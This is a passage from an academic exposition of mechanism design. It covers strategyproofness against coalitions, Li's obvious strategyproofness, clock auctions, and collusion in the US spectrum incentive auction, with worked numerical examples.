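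The stronger condition is not necessary, though. Hirata and Kasuya construct an employer who violates it, yet the mechanism is still weakly group strategyproof. This remains true when the market also includes other employers who satisfy the condition and never hire fewer people when they receive more offers.

### Dividing a fixed total

When agents divide a fixed total, a strategyproof rule can still be bossy, meaning that an agent can change the others' shares by changing her report while her own share stays the same. In some of these problems, however, only one strategyproof rule satisfies efficiency and equal treatment, and it is also strongly group strategyproof.

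Moulin's uniform-gains rule starts from an equal split and moves every agent towards her preferred share, making the smallest movement as large as the constraints allow, then the next smallest, and so on. Suppose four partners divide 100 shares in a company, and no two may hold more than 66 between them. Their preferred holdings are 10, 15, 35 and 40. Starting from 25 each, the last two can gain at most 16 shares together, so everyone moves by 8, and the result is 17, 17, 33 and 33.

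Moulin (2017) proved that, when agents have single-peaked preferences over their own shares and the constraints treat them alike, the uniform gains rule is the only efficient, symmetric and continuous rule that is strongly group strategyproof. He asked whether individual strategyproofness would be enough to single out this rule. Chen (2026), in *Individual incentives and uniform gains under symmetric constraints*, proves that it is, even without continuity, for two to six agents when shares are bounded and averages of feasible divisions are also feasible. Under these conditions, if no single agent can manipulate an efficient and symmetric rule, no coalition can either.

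Chen's result for any number of agents adds the condition that an agent's share must not change if she reports different preferences with the same preferred share. With the others' reports fixed, her share is then the median of her preferred share, the share she would get by reporting the lowest possible preferred share, and the share she would get by reporting the highest. These medians, together with symmetry, efficiency and the fixed total, determine the whole division. It is not known whether the extra condition is necessary for more than six agents.

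## Mechanisms played step by step

Most of the mechanisms so far ask agents to report everything at once. A designer can also let them act in turn, as in an auction where the price rises until all bidders but one have dropped out. If everyone is honest, the outcome can be the same either way. But the order of moves changes what an agent knows when she acts and how hard it is for her to see that honesty is safe.

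### Obvious strategyproofness

Suppose a bidder in a sealed second-price auction values the item at 10 and wonders whether to bid 11. If she bids 11, she may win at a price of 3 and gain 7. If she bids 10, she may lose and gain nothing. To see that 10 is still the better bid, she has to compare the two bids for each set of bids her rivals might make.

In an ascending clock auction, the price rises steadily, and the last bidder left buys the item at the price where her last rival quit. Suppose a bidder values the item at 10 and the price has reached 6. If she quits now, she gets 0, and if she stays and plans to quit at 10, she gets at least 0. Once the price is above 10, staying can only lose her money. She can therefore decide when to quit without considering what her rivals will do.

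Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, turns this difference into a definition. Take any point where an agent acts, and any plan that departs from honest play there for the first time. Honest play is obviously dominant if, at every such point,

$$\text{worst result of staying honest}\;\ge\;\text{best result of deviating},$$

where the worst and the best are taken over everything that the other agents and chance might still do. A mechanism is obviously strategyproof if honest play is obviously dominant for every agent, whatever her preferences.

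Obvious strategyproofness is a property of the procedure, since the clock auction has it and the sealed auction does not, although both give the same result when bidders are honest. A rule has an obviously strategyproof form if some obviously strategyproof procedure produces its outcomes.

Li proves that an agent who knows which results may follow each of her actions, but cannot compare them case by case, can recognise a strategy as dominant if and only if it is obviously dominant. In a laboratory experiment with 144 people, clock auctions led to fewer mistakes than sealed auctions. In the last five of ten rounds, the second-highest bid differed from the second-highest value by an average of $4.99 in sealed auctions and $1.77 in clock auctions. When people chose prizes by serial dictatorship, 36% of games ended in the wrong allocation if they submitted rankings, compared with 7% if they picked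 in turn.

### Why coalitions fail

Every obviously strategyproof mechanism is weakly group strategyproof. Suppose a coalition agrees on a dishonest plan. Play under the plan matches honest play until some member first departs from honesty. At that point, the honest outcome is one she might get by staying honest, and the plan's outcome is one she might get by deviating. Because the mechanism is obviously strategyproof, the honest outcome is at least as good for her, so she does not gain from the plan.

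Her partners cannot make up for this later in the game, because the best result of deviating already assumes that everyone else does whatever suits her best.

The tea rule shows what goes wrong without this property. Suppose the two agents name their drinks in public, agent 1 first. Agent 2 can then react to agent 1's report, and could promise to say "tea" if and only if she does. If agent 1 likes coffee, she may get no prize if she says so and may get one if she says "tea". Honesty is then no longer best for her, although it was when both agents reported at once.

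### Groups that know their own plans

A coalition's members know more than a single agent does, because they know what their partners intend. Arribillaga, Massó and Neme (2025), in *Group Obvious Strategy-proofness*, ask whether honesty remains obvious to them. Take a coalition $S$ with a joint plan, and look at the points that play can reach under the plan where a member would depart from honesty for the first time. At each of these points, she compares two sets of results:

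- the results that may follow if all of $S$ plays honestly from there on;
- the results that may follow if all of $S$ carries out the plan.

In both cases, she is uncertain only about the agents outside $S$. Honest play is group obviously dominant if, for every plan, there is some member who, at each of her points of departure, finds every result in the first set at least as good as every result in the second. A rule is group obviously strategyproof if some procedure makes honest play group obviously dominant for every coalition at every preference profile.

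Arribillaga and colleagues prove that this requirement is equivalent to obvious strategyproofness, although it looks stronger. A single agent who compares honesty with a deviation has to allow for anything that anyone else might do. A member of a coalition takes her partners' behaviour as given, so the results she considers possible under each option are among those she would consider if she acted alone. If every possible result of honesty is at least as good as every possible result of the deviation when she acts alone, the same is true within the coalition. This holds for every member, so the same procedure meets both requirements.

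The theorem leads to another case in which individual and group strategyproofness coincide. In a round-table mechanism, agents take turns, and each turn narrows the preferences the agent may have. Mackenzie showed in 2020 that every rule with an obviously strategyproof form has an obviously strategyproof round-table form. Arribillaga and colleagues point out that individual, group, obvious and group obvious strategyproofness are equivalent in round-table mechanisms.

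Unlike the equivalences in the last two sections, this one needs no condition on preferences or on bossiness. But individual strategyproofness is a stronger requirement here, because honesty must be best against every strategy of the others, including those that react to what an agent has just revealed. If the worst result of honesty were worse than the best result of a lie, the others could punish honesty and reward the lie, as agent 2 does with her promise in the tea rule.

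### Composites with no obvious form

It also follows that if a coalition can manipulate a composite, no procedure makes the composite obviously strategyproof, even if every component has an obviously strategyproof form.

The two voters who traded votes are an example. Each proposal passed if at least one of them supported it. For a single proposal, the designer can ask the voters in turn whether they insist on it. A supporter gets what she wants by saying yes, and an opponent cannot do worse by saying no, since her yes would pass the proposal. Each vote therefore has an obviously strategyproof form. The two votes combined have no such form, because both voters gain if they both oppose everything.

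The same goes for two second-price auctions. Each can run as a clock auction, but two bidders both gain if each stays out of the other's auction, as shown earlier. Running the clocks together or one after the other cannot prevent this. Suppose they run in sequence, and bidder 2 values the first item at 8 and the second at 10. When the first item's price reaches 5, she may end up with nothing if she stays in, but she may get the second item free if she quits.

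Bade and Gonczarowski (2016), in *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness*, prove more generally that, with two or more goods, a rule has no obviously strategyproof form if it gives each good to a bidder who values it most and charges nothing to bidders who win nothing. This is true even if values are additive. When values are whole numbers, the result also covers payment rules besides VCG, such as one where the seller gives half a dollar back to every winner who pays something.

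Their proof restricts each bidder to three chosen types and shows that whoever moves first has no obviously dominant action. They reduce all other cases to that of two bidders and two goods, which has a shorter proof that uses a coalition. Let bidder 1 value the goods at 10 and 8, and bidder 2 at 8 and 10. Suppose each reports 1 instead of 8.

1. When both are honest, bidder 1 wins the first good and pays at least 7. If she paid less, a bidder with values of 7 and 8, who wins nothing by being honest, could gain by reporting 10 and 8. So bidder 1 gains at most 3.
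2. After the joint lie, bidder 1 wins the same good and pays at most 2. A bidder who reported 2 and 1 would win that good too, and strategyproofness requires the same payment from her. If it were more than 2, a bidder with those values would rather report 0 for both goods and win nothing. So bidder 1 now gains at least 8.
3. The same holds for bidder 2. The pair can therefore manipulate every rule of this kind, so none of them has an obviously strategyproof form.

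Such coalitions may also quickly notice their opportunity. *Obvious Group Manipulations and Top Trading Cycles* (2026) calls a joint lie obvious if the coalition can tell that it is profitable knowing only which outcomes each of its joint reports could lead to. If the coalition contains all the agents, each joint report leads to a single outcome, so every profitable lie is obvious. This applies to the two bidders here when nobody else takes part.

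### Safe rules that are not obvious

A mechanism that resists coalitions may have no obviously strategyproof form. The median of three or more best points is strongly group strategyproof, but Bade and Gonczarowski show that it has no such form. The first agent to speak may do worse by being honest, if the others all name a different point, than by lying, if they all name her favourite. Choosing the leftmost best point has an obviously strategyproof form if the line has a left end. The designer moves along the line from that end and stops as soon as any agent asks.

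Top trading cycles is strongly group strategyproof too, but Li proves that it has no obviously strategyproof form with three or more agents. Suppose each of three agents likes her own house least, and agent 1, the first to make a real choice, likes agent 2's house best. If agent 1 asks for that house, the other two may trade with each other and leave her with her own. If she asks for agent 3's house instead, agent 3 may want agent 1's house, and agent 1 then gets her second choice.

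Bade and Gonczarowski think the definition is sometimes too strict. In one of their examples, a bidder who values a bottle of wine at 4 also wants a violin, which the seller auctions later. Nobody else bids in both auctions, and the other violin bidders know nothing about the wine, so no coalition can benefit all its members. Yet staying in the wine auction at a price of 3 is not obviously dominant, because she may end up with neither item, and if she quits, she may get the violin for nothing. It is hard to see why honesty should be less obvious to her than in a single auction, especially if the sales are months apart. Comparing the worst outcome of staying with the best outcome of quitting makes more sense when the same rivals bid in both auctions, since one of them could then reward her for quitting the first.

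### Composites that stay obvious

Some ways of assembling a mechanism preserve obvious strategyproofness, such as drawing a component publicly before anyone acts, because every agent then faces the same comparisons as in the component alone. Agents can still gain on average from agreements made before the draw, as the two friends choosing a restaurant did.

Components can also run in sequence if each agent acts in only one of them and cares only about her own result there. She then compares only results within that component. Later components may depend on anything that earlier agents revealed. For example, the first agent to pick a house may determine who picks next by how she ranks the remaining houses, but the agent she helps cannot do anything for her in return. The tea rule fails the condition because each agent acts in one component and gets her prize from the other.

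### Clock auctions with many prices

Milgrom and Segal (2020) study a large class of obviously strategyproof auctions in *Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation*. In the version for a buyer, each seller has one item and starts with a high price offer. In each round, the auction lowers some of the offers. A seller whose offer falls may leave for good or accept the lower price. When the offers stop falling, the remaining sellers sell at their last prices. Different sellers can face different prices, and the rule for lowering them can be as complicated as the buyer likes. This is called a deferred-acceptance clock auction because it rejects sellers one by one and accepts nobody until the end.

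An honest seller stays as long as her offer is at least her value for the item. She never loses money this way, while leaving earlier gives her nothing and staying longer can only make her sell at a loss. She does not have to understand the pricing rule, or trust the buyer to follow it, as long as her offer never rises and she can leave whenever it falls. So honesty is an obviously dominant strategy, and the auction is weakly group strategyproof. Moulin mechanisms and the double auctions that reject pairs from worst to best can also run as clock auctions of this type.

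Suppose three television stations stand in a row and the government has one channel left. Stations 1 and 3 can share it, but station 2 interferes with both. The government must therefore buy out either station 2 or both of the others. Stations 1 and 3 value their broadcasting rights at 3 each, and station 2 at 10.

VCG buys out stations 1 and 3 and pays each 10 − 3 = 7. If both report 0, each receives 10, so the pair can manipulate VCG. A clock auction might offer a price $q$ to stations 1 and 3 and $2q$ to station 2, and lower $q$ gradually. Station 2 leaves when $q$ reaches 5 and then needs the channel, so stations 1 and 3 must sell, and their price stays at 5. They cannot raise that price together, because it depends only on when station 2 leaves.

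However, the clock auction may buy out the wrong stations. If station 1 values its rights at 6 and station 3 values its rights at 1, station 1 leaves first, when $q$ reaches 6. The government then has to buy out station 2 for 12. This takes a station worth 10 off the air, when the government could have removed stations 1 and 3, which are worth 7 together.

Clock auctions also make it easy to add a budget limit. If the total price is too high when the offers stop falling, the auction lowers them further. With a budget of 8, stations 1 and 3 in the first example would sell for 4 each. Adding a budget check to VCG, however, can make it lose even individual strategyproofness. Suppose the government cancels the purchase if it costs more than 13. If the stations report honestly, the total is 14 and nothing is sold. But if station 1 reports 5 instead of 3, station 3's payment falls from 7 to 5,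 the total is 12, and station 1 sells for 7.

A buyer can also collect sealed reports and have a computer bid for the sellers in the clock auction. As Milgrom and Segal note, this version remains weakly group strategyproof but is no longer obviously strategyproof. Protection against joint misreports comes from the rule that maps reports to outcomes, so it remains when the procedure changes, but sellers can no longer easily see that honesty is safe.

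### The US spectrum auction

The US Federal Communications Commission used a clock auction of this kind in 2016 and 2017 to buy broadcasting rights from television stations. It moved the remaining stations to other channels and sold the cleared spectrum to mobile operators. It paid the stations about $10.1 billion and raised almost $20 billion from the operators.

Milgrom and Segal, who advised the commission, explain why VCG was impractical. Fitting the remaining stations into the available channels meant satisfying more than a million interference constraints, and nobody could compute the best solution in a reasonable time. An approximate solution would not have been good enough either, because VCG payments are differences between large totals. With 2,000 stations, a 1% error in one total would change a payment by 20 times the value of an average station.

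The clock auction only had to determine whether a particular station could still go back on the air, and it ran about 75,000 such checks. If the software did not find a way in time, the auction left that station's price unchanged. Software failures could therefore make the result more expensive or less efficient, but they gave no station a reason to lie.

In simulations with 202 stations in and around New York, the clock auction bought out stations whose total value was on average 5% above the minimum possible, and it paid 24% less than VCG. The budget rule also affected the real auction, in which the commission reduced its target for cleared spectrum three times before the operators' bids covered the costs.

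### Side payments and owners of several stations

The guarantee is only weak group strategyproofness, so an agent can still help others at no loss to itself. In the example with three stations, suppose $q$ starts at 12. If station 2 leaves immediately, stations 1 and 3 sell for 12 each instead of 5, and station 2 keeps its rights as before. The other two gain 14 between them and could pay station 2 for its help. Li rules out such payments by assuming that no money changes hands between agents after the mechanism ends. Dropping that assumption can severely limit the choice of mechanism. Hagen (2023), in *Collusion-proof mechanisms for multi-unit procurement*, finds that a buyer of identical units must offer a fixed price per unit if sellers can exchange both money and units.

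A company that owns stations 1 and 2 can withdraw station 2 at the start and sell station 1 for 12 instead of 5, without having to pay anyone. Honesty is therefore not even individually optimal for this company. The theorem does not apply to it, because Milgrom and Segal assume that each bidder has only one item to sell. They recommended the design mainly to attract small broadcasters, most of whom would sell at most one station in any market. Investors bought several stations in the same markets after the design was largely complete.

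Doraszelski, Seim and colleagues (2025), in *Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction*, estimate the stations' values and simulate the auction with the actual ownership pattern. When owners of several stations withhold some of them, total payments rise by 13.5% for the amount of spectrum the auction finally cleared, and by 42.4% for the larger amount the commission first aimed for. Owners of single stations benefit almost as much, as station 3 does in the example. These figures do not show how much withholding took place, because the law keeps the bids secret.

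Doraszelski and colleagues also test a rule that stops such owners from withdrawing only the stations that are unlikely to sell for much. In their simulations, the rule removes 71% to 89% of the increase in payments.
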